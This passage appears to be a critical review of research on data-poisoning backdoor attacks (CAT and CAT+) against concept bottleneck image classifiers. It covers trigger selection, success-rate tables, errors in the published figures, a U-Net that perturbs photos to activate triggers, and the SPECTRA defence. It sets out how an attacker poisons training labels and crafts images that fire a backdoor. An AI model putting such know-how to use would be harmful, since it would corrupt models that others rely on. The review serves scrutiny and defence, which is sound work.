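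*Guarding the Gate* repeats the formula without resolving the ambiguity, but adds that the trigger values in CAT+ need not be all ones or all zeros. On the bird data, a CAT+ trigger is still likely to consist mostly of ones, as in CAT, because a 0 is usually too common to indicate any one species. If 4,800 of 6,000 records lack a concept, p for the value 0 can be at most 0.00625, even if every albatross lacks it.

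The code would show which method the experiments used. In the 2024 version, Lai and colleagues named a GitHub repository as the project website and promised to release the code on publication. They repeated the promise in the 2026 version, but without the code, the public definition of the search remains ambiguous.

### What the missing step means for the results

If CAT+ counts existing records, its trigger is a list of the target species' most distinctive features. The bird attributes fall into only 28 groups, so 20 well-chosen values could describe much of an albatross. Setting a gull's predicted concepts to these values would resemble a normal test-time intervention, and even an unpoisoned model might predict "albatross".

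If the search alters target records, this is much less likely. The trigger would consist of rare values with no particular connection to albatrosses, so a clean model would be unlikely to predict that class in response. Lai and colleagues write elsewhere that CAT+ can find concepts that don't matter for normal classification but strongly affect the target class. That description fits altering target records better, although Z contains no term for relevance to the clean task.

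When CAT+ was tested with 20-concept triggers on 50 target species, it succeeded on fewer than 1% of inputs for four species and on more than 90% for some others. The very low rates would be surprising if CAT+ picked the target's own features, so they count against that idea. But a trigger that is nearly the same for every species doesn't easily explain the results either, because one might then expect similar success rates.

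How the two attacks differ therefore depends on the missing step. As Lai and colleagues describe them, CAT selects concepts with little bearing on the target class, while CAT+ selects concepts correlated with it. If CAT+ instead alters target records during its search, both attacks probably tend to select rare concepts, CAT+ more directly.

### The cost of the search

Both methods are cheap. Lai and colleagues timed the selection on the bird data five times for each trigger size and report these averages:

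| Trigger size | CAT (seconds) | CAT+ (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.16 | 3.73 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 8.96 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 15.86 |
| 15 | 1.30 | 22.86 |
| 20 | 1.75 | 29.29 |

CAT's running time hardly depends on the trigger size, because CAT fits one regression and uses it to select all the concepts. Individual CAT runs take from 0.67 to 4.73 seconds for 20 concepts. CAT+ takes about 1.4 seconds longer for each extra concept, because it scores every concept-value pair again in each round. With 116 concepts and two values each, 20 rounds require about 4,600 scores. An exhaustive search for a 20-concept trigger would have to compare about 10²⁸ candidates.

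CAT+ may not need the repeated rounds. Changing the labels for "striped wing" doesn't affect the labels for "olive eyes", so the scores of the remaining concepts stay the same from one round to the next, whether the search counts existing records or alters only target records. The attacker could score every pair once, sort the list and take the best value of each of the top 20 concepts, which would probably take about as long as CAT. Repetition is useful in *BITE* because inserting one trigger word can fill a place another could have taken and change which others would sound natural in the sentence.

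### Concepts with more than two values

Some concepts are graded, such as the severity of a bone spur on a scale from 0 to 4. For these, Lai and colleagues multiply Z by a distance term, the sum of the squared differences between the chosen value v and every possible value $v_i$:

$$Z_{\text{graded}}=Z\cdot\sum_i (v_i-v)^2$$

On the five-point scale, the sum is 30 for the values 0 and 4, 15 for 1 and 3, and 10 for 2. A severity of 4 therefore gets three times the score of a severity of 2 with the same p. When a concept has only two values, the sum is always 1, so the formula reduces to the original.

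The new term favours extreme values even when they are common. If most knees in a dataset had no bone spur, the value 0 would get the same bonus as the value 4, although it would add far less to the trigger's rarity. The term also depends on each concept's scale, so the attack would tend to choose a concept graded from 0 to 10 over one graded from 0 to 4, unless the attacker rescaled them first. Lai and colleagues call the extension continuous, but it needs a fixed list of possible values, and they report no experiments with it.

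## Which attack design succeeds most often?

Across 50 target species, CAT+ has an average success rate of 34% and CAT 31%, and each beats the other on about half of the species. Lai and colleagues report that CAT+ beats every other design on the bird species behind their main results, with a success rate of up to 93%, but that species is an unusually favourable target. These concept-space tests all write the trigger directly into g's output, so they show how f reacts to the trigger, whether or not any photograph could produce it. When the group started from images instead, the success rate was 53.29%.

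### The main comparison

The attacked model is a jointly trained concept bottleneck model (CBM). A ResNet-50, a standard pretrained image network, predicts the concepts, and a small network with one hidden layer predicts the class. Lai and colleagues chose class 0, the first of the 200 bird species, as the target.

The paper does not state whether g outputs probabilities or raw scores, and the trigger's strength depends on which it is. Under the usual conversion, a raw score of 1 means a probability of only 73%, and a raw score of 0 means 50%. If g outputs raw scores, setting them to 1 or 0 would therefore give a much weaker signal than marking a concept as certainly present or certainly absent.

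With 20 trigger concepts and 10% of the training records altered, the results were:

| How the attacker chooses concepts | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 80.70% |
| At random | 5.78% | 73.13% |
| Highest variance | 12.65% | 75.40% |
| CAT | 59.28% | 75.03% |
| Largest gradients | 76.45% | 73.90% |
| CAT+ | 93.01% | 75.53% |

CAT comes third, 17 points behind the gradient rule. An attacker with all the training data could train the model that this rule requires. Lai and colleagues argue that the gradient rule lowers clean accuracy more than CAT+ does. The gap is 1.6 points, and the clean accuracy of CAT+ varies by almost 2 points between target species, so a single run is weak evidence of a difference. They tested the gradient and variance rules only in this setting. An earlier version of their paper has the same CAT and CAT+ results but none of the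 three baselines.

All five attacks lower clean accuracy by 5 to 8 points. Much of that damage probably comes from the false class labels on a tenth of the photographs, which are common to all five. An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion would alter fewer records. The next table gives the success rate for each injection rate, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Records altered | Random | CAT | CAT+ |
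|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | not reported | 6.89% (80.82%) | 57.70% (80.81%) |
| 2% | 0.36% (79.22%) | 24.36% (80.39%) | 77.65% (80.26%) |
| 5% | 1.27% (76.86%) | 35.90% (78.22%) | 87.51% (78.82%) |
| 10% | 5.78% (73.13%) | 59.28% (75.03%) | 93.01% (75.53%) |

The 1% result is the most worrying because altering about 60 records was enough for CAT+ to succeed on 57.70% of the test birds, with no loss of clean accuracy. The lack of a test on an unpoisoned model also matters most here, because part of that success rate could come from f's normal behavior. Poisoning clearly contributes something, since increasing the share of altered records from 1% to 10% adds another 35 percentage points.

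CAT has lower success rates but provides clearer evidence of a planted backdoor. Its success rate starts at 6.89% and rises by 52 percentage points as the attacker alters more records, so most of its final success probably comes from the poisoning.

### Trigger size and the choice of image network

Lai and colleagues conclude that both attacks become more effective as the trigger grows. They also tested CAT+ with a Vision Transformer (ViT), a different type of image network, in place of the ResNet-50. These are the success rates for class 0 with 10% of records altered:

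| Trigger size | CAT, ResNet-50 | CAT+, ResNet-50 | CAT+, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.55% | 26.65% | – |
| 5 | 7.15% | 42.45% | – |
| 8 | 19.17% | 63.72% | 20.23% |
| 10 | 16.20% | 50.78% | 22.28% |
| 12 | 36.26% | 64.40% | 31.75% |
| 15 | 37.46% | 39.37% | 42.30% |
| 17 | 52.64% | 66.69% | 70.85% |
| 20 | 59.28% | 93.01% | 72.05% |
| 23 | 52.41% | 90.65% | – |

Larger triggers generally succeed more often, but the success rate of CAT+ on the ResNet-50 falls by 25 percentage points between 12 and 15 concepts, then rises by 54 between 15 and 20. CAT+ adds concepts one at a time, so the 15-concept trigger should contain the whole 12-concept trigger, which would mean that adding three concepts made the attack much less successful.

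Random variation between training runs is an unlikely cause, because the same dip appears at all six injection rates. It also appears in a separate set of runs in *Guarding the Gate*, where the success rate is 68.49% with 12 concepts, 47.29% with 15 and 71.20% with 17. Evidently the success rate depends heavily on which concepts the trigger contains, not only how many. If CAT+ scores each concept separately, as seems likely, it can't account for concepts that work badly together.

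The ViT model's clean accuracy fell from 87.30% to 81.48% when the attack altered 20 concepts and 10% of records. With 2% of records altered, the attack still succeeded on 48.47% of inputs, and clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Lai and colleagues infer that CAT+ does not depend on the image network, because it exploits the mapping from concepts to classes.

The results from Lai and colleagues support a weaker claim, that the attack works on both networks but the network affects what f learns, as one would expect under joint training. CAT+ picks its trigger from the labels alone, so both networks should have received the same triggers. Yet the success rate on the ViT is 21 points lower with 20 concepts and 43 points lower with eight, and the dip at 15 concepts disappears. The ViT test also covers just one species, and they did not run CAT on the ViT.

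### Fifty target species

With the ResNet-50 and class 0 as the target, CAT+ beat CAT in all 54 combinations of trigger size and injection rate. This looks decisive, but all 54 comparisons involve the same species. Lai and colleagues also ran both attacks on every fourth species, from class 0 to class 196, with 20 concepts and 10% of records altered. They list the 50 results without averaging them. A recalculation gives:

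| | CAT | CAT+ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 31.2% | 34.0% |
| Median success rate | 32.7% | 22.8% |
| Lowest | 0.24% | 0.03% |
| Highest | 90.61% | 95.11% |
| Species with a rate above 50% | 12 | 18 |
| Species with a rate below 5% | 12 | 8 |
| Species on which it beats the other attack | 24 | 26 |

CAT+ has a higher mean success rate than CAT but a lower median. The difference in means is 2.8 points, with a standard error of about 5, so chance could easily produce it, and either attack could be somewhat better on average. The data do not support the claim that CAT+ "significantly outperforms" CAT, except on class 0 and species like it. Class 0 has the second-highest success rate of the 50 species for CAT+ and the seventh-highest for CAT.

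CAT and CAT+ nearly tie overall, but their success rates differ widely on individual species. On class 144, CAT succeeds on 90.61% of inputs and CAT+ on 9.94%. On class 148, CAT succeeds on 0.36% and CAT+ on 76.79%. The two attacks differ by 28 percentage points on a typical species, and their success rates are almost uncorrelated (about 0.12), so a species that is easy for one attack is hardly more likely to be easy for the other.

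For each species, an attacker could poison a private copy of the model with each attack and use whichever works better. This would give an average success rate of 47%, and a rate above 50% for 25 of the 50 species, assuming the private copy behaves like the victim's model. For four species (classes 4, 104, 136 and 176), neither attack reaches 3%.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge the variation and suggest that it reflects how similar the species are and how sparse their concept labels are, but they do not test either idea. Some of it may also be noise, since they report a single result for each species. *Guarding the Gate* gives a rough idea of how much results change when the group repeats an experiment. With 20 concepts, its success rates for unprotected models are:

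| Records altered | CAT, attack paper | CAT, defence paper | CAT+, attack paper | CAT+, defence paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 24.36% | 30.33% | 77.65% | 72.36% |
| 5% | 35.90% | 44.66% | 87.51% | 89.68% |
| 10% | 59.28% | 60.48% | 93.01% | 92.40% |

The defence paper does not name the target class for these runs, but the close match suggests class 0. The largest disagreement is about 9 points, far less than the differences between species. CAT's trigger depends partly on a random draw of records, so its results might be less stable for other species than for class 0.

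The table of 13 target species in the same defence paper repeats figures from the attack paper's 10% experiment and labels them as 5%, so it is not a replication of the species results. Nine of its 26 success rates for unprotected models are also listed under the wrong species, according to the full list of 50 species. For class 48, for example, the table gives a CAT+ rate of 95.11%, which is the result for class 52. The correct rate is 4.51%. All nine errors inflate the rate, and together they raise the CAT+ average for these 13 species from 34% to 59%.

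### Why does a random trigger fail?

Random selection succeeded 5.78% of the time, which Lai and colleagues treat as proof that careful selection is essential. By the counting argument, any fixed pattern this rare should succeed, so the low rate needs another explanation.

The pattern may not have been fixed. Lai and colleagues never state whether they used one random set of concepts for all altered records or drew a new set for each. They describe the baseline as a way to isolate the effect of their concept filter, which suggests a single set. They also compare it to BadNets, an early backdoor attack on image classifiers that repeats the same visual trigger. But their abstract contrasts CAT with "naive attacks that randomly corrupt concepts", which could describe a new draw for each record. In that case, no particular combination would recur, so the baseline's failure would be little evidence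 about how to choose a fixed trigger.

Random selection may also have done badly by chance. The group reports one success rate for it at each injection rate, without repeated draws. CAT scored below 5.78% on 12 of the 50 species, so one low result does not show that a method fails everywhere. But random selection also did badly on the animal dataset AwA, where it reached 8.96% with 10% of records altered, and two unlucky draws are less likely than one.

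If the set was fixed and the draws were typical, the most plausible explanation for the failure is that g did not learn to reproduce the pattern. Poisoning an independently trained CBM with the same random trigger would test this, because its f learns directly from the labelled concepts. If that attack succeeded, the failure under joint training would be due to g. Repeating the test with ten or twenty random sets would also show how much the result depends on which set is drawn.

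Some of the 5.78% may not be due to the trigger, because a model trained on hundreds of mislabelled birds could also assign some birds without the trigger to the target class. Lai and colleagues do not report how often this happens, so the small rise from 0.36% to 5.78% as poisoning increases is hard to interpret.

### The animal dataset

CAT and CAT+ are about equally successful on AwA. Lai and colleagues tested two target classes there, with triggers of up to 17 of the 85 concepts. With the full 17 concepts, the success rates were:

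| Target and attack | 2% altered | 5% altered | 10% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0, random | 1.58% | 2.76% | 8.96% |
| Class 0, CAT | 31.43% | 50.03% | 64.80% |
| Class 0, CAT+ | 25.32% | 45.37% | 65.32% |
| Class 2, CAT | 44.34% | 62.42% | 79.22% |
| Class 2, CAT+ | 44.18% | 64.85% | 79.13% |

Across all seven trigger sizes and three injection rates, CAT has the higher success rate in 15 of the 21 comparisons on class 0, and CAT+ has the higher rate in 15 of the 21 on class 2. On class 0, CAT does far better than CAT+ when triggers are small. With a five-concept trigger and 10% of records altered, it succeeds on 27.67% of inputs, compared with 5.39% for CAT+.

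*Guarding the Gate* reports success rates of 48.24% for CAT and 63.81% for CAT+ with 5% of AwA records altered, the reverse of the order for class 0. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because *Guarding the Gate* does not name its target class and its unpoisoned model was more accurate (90.46%, compared with 84.68%). But they do show that neither attack reliably does better on this dataset.

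The attacks also reduce clean accuracy more on AwA than on birds. With 17-concept triggers and 10% of records altered, accuracy for class 0 drops from 84.68% to 76.13% under CAT and 76.99% under CAT+. With 2% altered, it stays close to 83%.

### Errors in the results for other datasets

Lai and colleagues also tested the attacks on the Large-scale Attribute Dataset (LAD), which has 78,017 images in five collections. They used four of the collections and left out hairstyles, where the unpoisoned model was only 58.25% accurate.

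Only 20 images in each class have concept labels. The researchers labelled the rest at random, setting the probability that an image is marked as having a concept to the share of the class's 20 labelled images that have it. If 15 of the 20 labelled images of an animal have horns, each of its other images has a 75% chance of being labelled as having horns, regardless of what it shows. About 92% of images in the animal collection have labels drawn this way, so these experiments test models trained on concept labels that are already very noisy.

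Several success rates that the researchers give for CAT+ in their discussion do not match their tables. All rates below are for class 0:

| Collection | Concepts | Best CAT result in the tables | Best CAT+ result in the tables | CAT+ rate in the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 123 | 74.33% | 79.67% | 93.82% |
| Electronics | 75 | 81.76% | 75.52% | 84.56% |
| Fruits | 58 | 97.22% | not reported | 96.69% |
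| Vehicles | 81 | not reported | 90.57% | "over 80%" |

The figures 93.82%, 84.56% and 96.69% come from the table for fruits, which Lai and colleagues label as a test of CAT. For animals, they compare 93.82%, as the CAT+ result, with 65.87% for CAT, an apparent lead of 28 points. The actual CAT+ result with the same trigger size and injection rate is 64.72%, slightly below CAT. For electronics, using the actual CAT+ result reduces its apparent lead from 34 points to less than 7, and CAT's best result is higher than CAT+'s. With 12 concepts and 10% of records altered, CAT succeeds on 81.76% of electronics inputs and CAT+ on 45.07%.

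The fruit results may be mislabeled and actually be for CAT+. That would support part of the claim about fruits, but not the claims about animals and electronics. Even then, Lai and colleagues present 96.69% as the rate with 2% of records altered, while the table gives 94.61% at 2% and 96.69% at 10%. They also write that CAT+ consistently beat CAT on vehicles, but report no CAT results for that collection.

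Two other results are odd. The CAT+ entry for electronics with two concepts and 2% of records altered is identical to the one for vehicles. It is almost certainly a copying error, because its clean accuracy of 83.96% is higher than the unpoisoned electronics model's 77.82%. On animals, CAT with 20 concepts succeeds on 74.33% of inputs when the attacker alters 5% of records, but on only 14.45% when the attacker alters 10%. Lai and colleagues do not comment on the drop, which could be due to a failed run or a typing error.

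In the LAD tables, both attacks can still reach high success rates on images other than birds and animals. With eight concepts and 2% of records altered, the attack on fruits succeeded on 94.61% of inputs, while clean accuracy fell only from 89.59% to 87.40%.

### Do more concepts make a model easier to attack?

Lai and colleagues suggest that a longer, more detailed list of concepts makes a CBM more vulnerable, because the attacker has more concepts to choose from. They base this on success rates of 93.01% for birds and 65.32% for AwA, which they say have 312 and 85 concepts respectively. However, the models they attacked used only 116 of the 312 bird attributes.

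The comparison also depends on the choice of target. CAT+ reaches 79% on the other AwA class tested and averages 34% over the 50 bird species, so different targets could reverse the conclusion. The LAD results don't fit the explanation either. Fruits have the shortest concept list but the highest success rate in any experiment, 97.22%, while the best result for animals, which have the longest list, is 79.67%.

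The datasets also differ in their number of classes, with 200 for birds and 50 for AwA. At a 10% injection rate, the altered records outnumber the real records of an average target class by about 20 to 1 on birds and about 5 to 1 on AwA. This might make the bird model easier to attack, whatever the number of concepts. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the fruit collection also has 50 classes.

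### Bounds that the results contradict

Besides their faulty bound on the loss of accuracy, Lai and colleagues derive limits on the success rate. Writing A for clean accuracy and Δ for the accuracy lost when the trigger is present, they state that

$$\frac{\Delta}{1-A}\;\le\;\text{ASR}\;\le\;\frac{\Delta}{A}$$

For the main CAT+ result, A is 0.7553 and accuracy with the trigger is at most 6.99%, so Δ is at least 0.6854. The lower limit on the success rate is then 0.6854 / 0.2447, or 280%, which is impossible.

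The same problem occurs whenever A is above one half and the trigger reduces accuracy, because 1 − A is then smaller than A and the lower limit exceeds the upper one. Every poisoned model in these experiments has a clean accuracy above 70%.

The upper limit can also fail on its own. Suppose the trigger affects only birds that the model already misclassifies, and sends them to the target class. No accuracy is lost, so the formula gives an upper limit of zero, although the attack has succeeded on some birds. A valid limit is simpler. Every bird from another species that ends up in the target class is an error, so the success rate cannot exceed the error rate with the trigger present:

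$$\text{ASR}\;\le\;1-(A-\Delta)$$

There is no corresponding lower limit above zero, because a trigger could also destroy accuracy by sending birds to other wrong classes.

Lai and colleagues also offer a proof that poisoning hardly affects clean accuracy, but they assume that retraining does not significantly change the model's behaviour on clean data, which is essentially the conclusion. In practice, the loss in clean accuracy depends on the injection rate. For CAT+ on birds, it is 0.4 points at 2% and 5.2 points at 10%.

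They propose a Bayesian estimate of the attack's chance of success, which treats every backdoor experiment as an independent trial with the same success probability θ. They do not report an estimate of θ. A single value would be of little use to an attacker targeting a particular species, since the success rate of CAT+ ranges from 0.03% to 95.11% depending on the target.

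## Can the attacker set off the trigger with an image alone?

An attacker who also has the trained model can sometimes set off the trigger with an image alone. Lai and colleagues trained a network to alter photographs so that the concept predictor g outputs the trigger, and the poisoned model then assigned 53.29% of the test birds to the target class. It is unknown how much of that success comes from the poisoning, because small changes to an image can also mislead a CBM trained on clean data, and Lai and colleagues report no result for such a model.

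### The step that concept-space tests leave out

Concept-space tests insert the trigger directly into g's output. An attacker who can only submit photographs must submit one that makes g output the trigger to activate the backdoor.

In an ordinary image backdoor, the attacker pastes the same patch onto the training images and later onto the input, so the model has already learned to respond to it. CAT and CAT+ don't alter the training photographs, so no visual pattern accompanies the trigger during training, and the attacker has to find one afterwards. Real birds hardly ever match a 20-concept trigger, which is part of why it works, so the attacker can't realistically wait for a bird that does.

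When Lai and colleagues first described the attack in 2024, they reported success rates only in concept space. They named the missing step Image2Trigger_c and posed it as a problem: find a network F that turns a photograph x into a new one for which

$$g(F(x))=c_{tc}$$

where $c_{tc}$ is a concept vector that contains the trigger. In the 2026 version they add a trained network and a success rate, although the appendix still describes the problem as open.

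### How Image2Trigger_c alters a photograph

The network is a U-Net, which compresses an image into a coarse summary and then expands it to full size, with shortcuts that preserve fine detail. For each photograph x, it produces a pattern of pixel changes δ, and the altered photograph is x′ = x + δ. Lai and colleagues trained it on the bird training set with a loss that has two parts:

$$L=L_{\text{concept}}+\alpha L_{\text{sim}}$$

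The first part is the distance between the concepts that the victim's g predicts for x′ and the trigger. The second is the distance between x′ and x, which keeps the changes small. The weight α sets the balance between them, but Lai and colleagues do not give its value.

The loss has no term for the class, so the U-Net is trained to produce the trigger concepts but isn't directly trained to make f predict the target. This makes it a reasonable test of whether the trigger can work from an image. However, it is unclear from the description whether the first distance covers only the 20 trigger concepts or all 116. If it covers only the trigger concepts, the other 96 can change too. They probably would, because g computes all the concepts from the same image features, and pixels that raise the score for a black wing may well raise the score for a black back.

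Lai and colleagues tested the U-Net on the full bird test set, using the CAT+ model with the 93.01% success rate in concept space. Its end-to-end rate was 53.29%. They judged the image changes by two standard measures. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of the two images, and identical images score 1. The altered photographs scored 0.92. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the typical pixel error on a logarithmic scale:

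$$\text{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMSE}}$$

The reported PSNR of 32.4 decibels corresponds to a root mean square difference (RMSE) of about 6 levels between the images, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Many viewers would overlook a change of that size in a busy photograph, though it might show up as texture in a plain sky. Lai and colleagues call the changes largely imperceptible, but they write under their example images that the comparison shows current limitations in image similarity. They report no test in which people looked for the changes.

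### Why does the success rate fall by 40 points?

Lai and colleagues attribute the drop from 93.01% to 53.29% to information lost in g. They also define a measure that could test this, the trigger success rate, which is the share of altered photographs for which g actually outputs the trigger. They never report it. If t is this share, a is the attack's success rate when g outputs the trigger and b is its success rate when g does not, then

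$$\text{ASR}=t\,a+(1-t)\,b$$

Suppose a is 93%, as in concept space. If the attack never works without the full trigger, t must be about 57%. If it works on 30% of the photographs for which g doesn't output the full trigger, t is only about 37%. It's even possible that g never outputs the full trigger and that all the successes come from partial triggers or changes to other concepts. The published figure is compatible with all of these cases.

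Lai and colleagues also wrongly label the concept-space rate an upper bound. The concept-space attack overwrites only 20 of the 116 scores, while an altered photograph can change all of them. If the additional changes also favour the target class, an attack from an image could succeed more often than one in concept space.

The end-to-end rate of 53.29% also doesn't match a whole number of photographs in the standard test set. That set has 5,794 photographs, of which 5,764 show birds from outside the target class. Out of those 5,764, 3,071 successes would give 53.28% and 3,072 would give 53.30%. If all 5,794 are counted, the nearest whole numbers of successes give the same two percentages. The concept-space rate does match a whole number, 5,361 out of 5,764. The end-to-end rate could be an average over several runs or batches, but Lai and colleagues do not describe it as one.

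The result also covers only one target species. CAT+ does unusually well on that species in concept space, so the rate for a typical species would probably be lower. They report no end-to-end results for CAT, for the animal datasets or for a lower injection rate.

### More access than the threat model allows

To train the U-Net, Lai and colleagues needed to know how each change in the pixels affected the victim's concept scores. The usual way is to compute gradients through g, which requires the model's weights. But under their threat model, the attacker has only the training data.

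An attacker without the weights could train a similar CBM on the same poisoned data, train the U-Net against that copy and hope that the altered photographs also set off the trigger in the victim model. Lai and colleagues do not test this. Sridhar reports that 73% of attacks on unpoisoned CBMs transferred between architectures, but gives no details of the experiment. Transfer may be harder for a long trigger, because the same pixels would have to produce similar predictions for 20 separate concepts in both models.

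The attacker must also be able to submit an altered image file. The U-Net computes a different pattern for each photograph, so the attacker can't print the trigger on a sticker or place it in front of the camera, as they could with a real object.

If the attacker does have the weights, the benefit of poisoning is less clear. They could train a U-Net to alter images so that the model predicts "albatross" directly, without poisoning the training data. Whether the backdoor makes this easier, or allows smaller changes to the image, depends on how well the direct attack works on a clean model.

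### Changing the concepts of an unpoisoned model

Before anyone proposed CAT, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) showed in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* that small changes to an image can alter the concepts a clean model predicts without changing the predicted class. In one of their examples, a knee x-ray keeps its arthritis grade while the score for a bone spur rises sharply, which could lead a doctor to treat a problem that isn't there.

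Their attack nudges every pixel slightly in the direction that changes the chosen concepts, recomputes the direction and repeats, for up to 5,000 steps. They ran it on 500 test images from each dataset, skipping those that the model already got wrong. On birds, it had these effects:

| Training | Targeted concepts erased | New concepts added, relative to the original number | Overlap of concept lists after a combined attack |
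|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 66% | 33% | 0.20 |
| Sequential | 56% | 30% | 0.23 |

The last column gives the concepts common to both lists as a share of all concepts on either list, so at 0.20 most of the model's description of the bird has changed. A standard attack that ignored the concepts erased only 1% of them from the jointly trained model, so an attacker has to target the concepts to change them this much.

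These results make it plausible that a U-Net could produce much of a trigger in a clean model. They may understate what is possible, because the attack stops as soon as it changes the predicted class, which is the change a backdoor attacker wants. But Sinha and colleagues erased concepts one at a time and could choose any absent concept to add, whereas the trigger requires 20 particular values at once.

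Their image changes may also have been larger. The limit for birds was 0.2 per pixel, which allows a change of 51 levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as in their formula. But the limits for their other two datasets are 30 and 10, which exceed that entire range, so the real size of the changes is uncertain.

### Is a CBM easier to mislead than an ordinary network?

Earlier studies disagreed on how robust concept bottleneck models (CBMs) are to attacks. Sinha and colleagues found concept predictions fragile, while Rasheed and colleagues (2024) found that CBMs kept a higher class accuracy than ordinary networks under weak to moderate attacks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) that robustness depends on what the attacker changes.

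They used an image generator that draws birds from a list of random numbers, called the latent vector. Part of the way through, the generator represents the bird by 15 concepts. An attacker can therefore change the latent vector, which alters the picture in many small ways, or change the generator's concepts, which alters features such as colour. In both cases the classifier receives only the finished picture. The comparison was between a ResNet-50 and a CBM built on the same network, using pictures that both models classified alike. These are the shares of pictures whose predicted class survived an attack optimised to change it:

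| What the attacker changed | Attack strength | Ordinary network | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent vector | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

The CBM was more robust to changes to the latent vector but less robust to changes to the concepts. The three-point gap in the last row is too small to mean much if the test used 200 pictures, as the paper's other tests did. The other gaps are larger, especially the one in the second row.

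The CBM's advantage on latent changes disappeared when Zhang and colleagues used random changes instead of an optimised attack. On birds, the CBM then changed its prediction slightly more often than the ordinary network at every strength they tried, though only one of the nine differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. Flipping one randomly chosen concept in the generator changed the CBM's prediction for 45% of the pictures, and flipping five changed it for 80%. The bird task is fragile largely because many of its species look alike. On a dataset of ten easily distinguished classes, five flips changed fewer than 1% of predictions.

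This result is relevant to the 53.29% because Lai and colleagues also used birds. If flipping one concept changes half of a clean model's predictions, a changed prediction is not evidence of a backdoor. Making a model classify half of all birds as one particular species out of 200 is much harder, and Zhang and colleagues did not test that. Their "concept-space" attacks also differ from the tests on CAT, because they change concepts inside the image generator rather than in the CBM's own concept layer. Their CBM differs from the poisoned ones too, because they added its concept layer to an already trained network and kept that network fixed.

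### The smallest change that moves a prediction

Sridhar works out how far a clean model's concepts have to move before f changes its mind. Assume that f is linear, with a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each class k. The model currently predicts class y for the concept vector c, and the attacker wants class t. The gap between their scores is

$$\beta=(w_y-w_t)^{\top}c+b_y-b_t$$

The shortest change to the concepts that puts t ahead of y by a small amount ε is

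$$\delta_{\min}=\frac{\beta+\varepsilon}{\lVert w_t-w_y\rVert^2}\,(w_t-w_y)$$

The change is in the direction of the difference between the two weight vectors, because moving that way closes the gap fastest. Ignoring ε, the length of the change is the gap divided by the length of that difference. If "gull" leads "albatross" by 3 points and the difference between their weight vectors has length 6, a change of length 0.5 is enough. The attacker could spread this over 25 concepts, changing each by only 0.1.

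This calculation shows why an attacker may not need a trigger to attack a clean model. The attacker can change many concepts slightly, each in whichever direction favours the target, instead of turning 20 fully on. In Sridhar's unprotected model, trained on 15 bird species with all 312 attributes, the change needed to reach the nearest other class has a reported norm, or length, of 0.46. Reaching a class of the attacker's choice would usually take a larger change.

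The formula only compares t with y, so a third class could still score highest. Sridhar gives a second solution that accounts for all the classes, but it is not the shortest one, because it puts every other class's score exactly ε below the target's, which means raising scores that were already far below it.

Whether an image can produce the required change is a separate question. If the concept vector can move by at most L for each unit of change in the pixels, then

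$$\lVert\delta_x\rVert\ge\frac{\lVert\delta_c\rVert}{L}$$

where $\delta_x$ is the change in the pixels and $\delta_c$ the change in the concepts. This gives a minimum for the attacker's effort. Sridhar concludes that a larger concept change always requires a larger pixel change, but that doesn't follow from two minimums. A short change in a direction that g rarely produces could be harder to achieve than a long change in a common one. The paper gives no value for L, and if L is large, the minimum is close to zero.

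### Can SPECTRA's figures be right?

SPECTRA, Sridhar's defence, tries to make the shortest successful change longer. It adds a third term to the concept and class losses during training:

$$L_{\text{stability}}=-\log\left(1+\lVert\delta_{\min}\rVert^2\right)$$

A longer $\delta_{\min}$ lowers this loss, and a weight $\lambda_s$ sets how much it counts. According to the abstract, SPECTRA raises the norm from 0.46 to over 4,200 and keeps accuracy within 2.2% of the original model's. The results show that these two achievements belong to different settings:

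| Weight $\lambda_s$ | Accuracy | Reported norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49,129,937 |

At Sridhar's recommended setting of 0.083, accuracy falls by 2 points and the norm is 14.30. At the setting where the norm is above 4,200, accuracy falls by more than 10 points.

A norm of 4,200 also cannot be a distance between concept vectors. In this model, each of the 312 concept scores lies between 0 and 1, so two vectors can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If a correctly classified bird were farther than that from every other class, f would predict the same species for every possible input. With 15 species, such a model would be right about 7% of the time, far below the reported 61.6%.

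Even 14.30 is too high. Two correctly classified birds of different species lie on opposite sides of the boundary between their classes, so their distances to it cannot add up to more than 17.7. If the species are equally common, the average distance for correctly classified birds is therefore at most about 8.8. Misclassified birds could be farther away, but they would hardly affect the result, because the reported norms equal one divided by the average of 1/distance, which gives very large distances little weight.

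Sridhar calls the quantity a "relative" norm without explaining what it is relative to, so it may not be a distance at all. Or the program may measure the distance to one chosen class instead of the nearest. Training could then make the number arbitrarily large by giving two species almost identical weights, since the formula divides by the difference between those weights. One of the two species would then always score higher than the other, whatever the concepts. Attacks between them would be impossible, but accuracy would also fall, as it did here.

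SPECTRA's stability term uses the labelled concepts and the weights of f, so it does not train g to resist changes in the pixels. The term also rewards distance from the boundary whichever side the bird is on, so training can lower the loss by moving a misclassified bird further onto the wrong side. Sridhar shows two altered albatross photographs that mislead the unprotected model and leave the SPECTRA model's prediction unchanged, but reports no success rate for attacks that alter the image.

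Nobody has tested SPECTRA on poisoned data, and it might help the attacker. Under ordinary joint training, f learns only from g's predictions, so a planted trigger may never reach it. SPECTRA's stability term would expose f directly to the altered concept labels. Once f started to classify an altered record as the target, the term would push the decision boundary farther from that record and strengthen the backdoor.

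### An experiment to separate the two causes

To find out how much of the 53.29% is due to poisoning, researchers would need to train three models with the same settings. The first learns from the data poisoned by CAT+ and the second from clean data. The third learns from records with the same false class labels but their original concept labels, which shows the effect of enlarging the target class without planting a trigger. The researchers would then run these tests on birds from other species:

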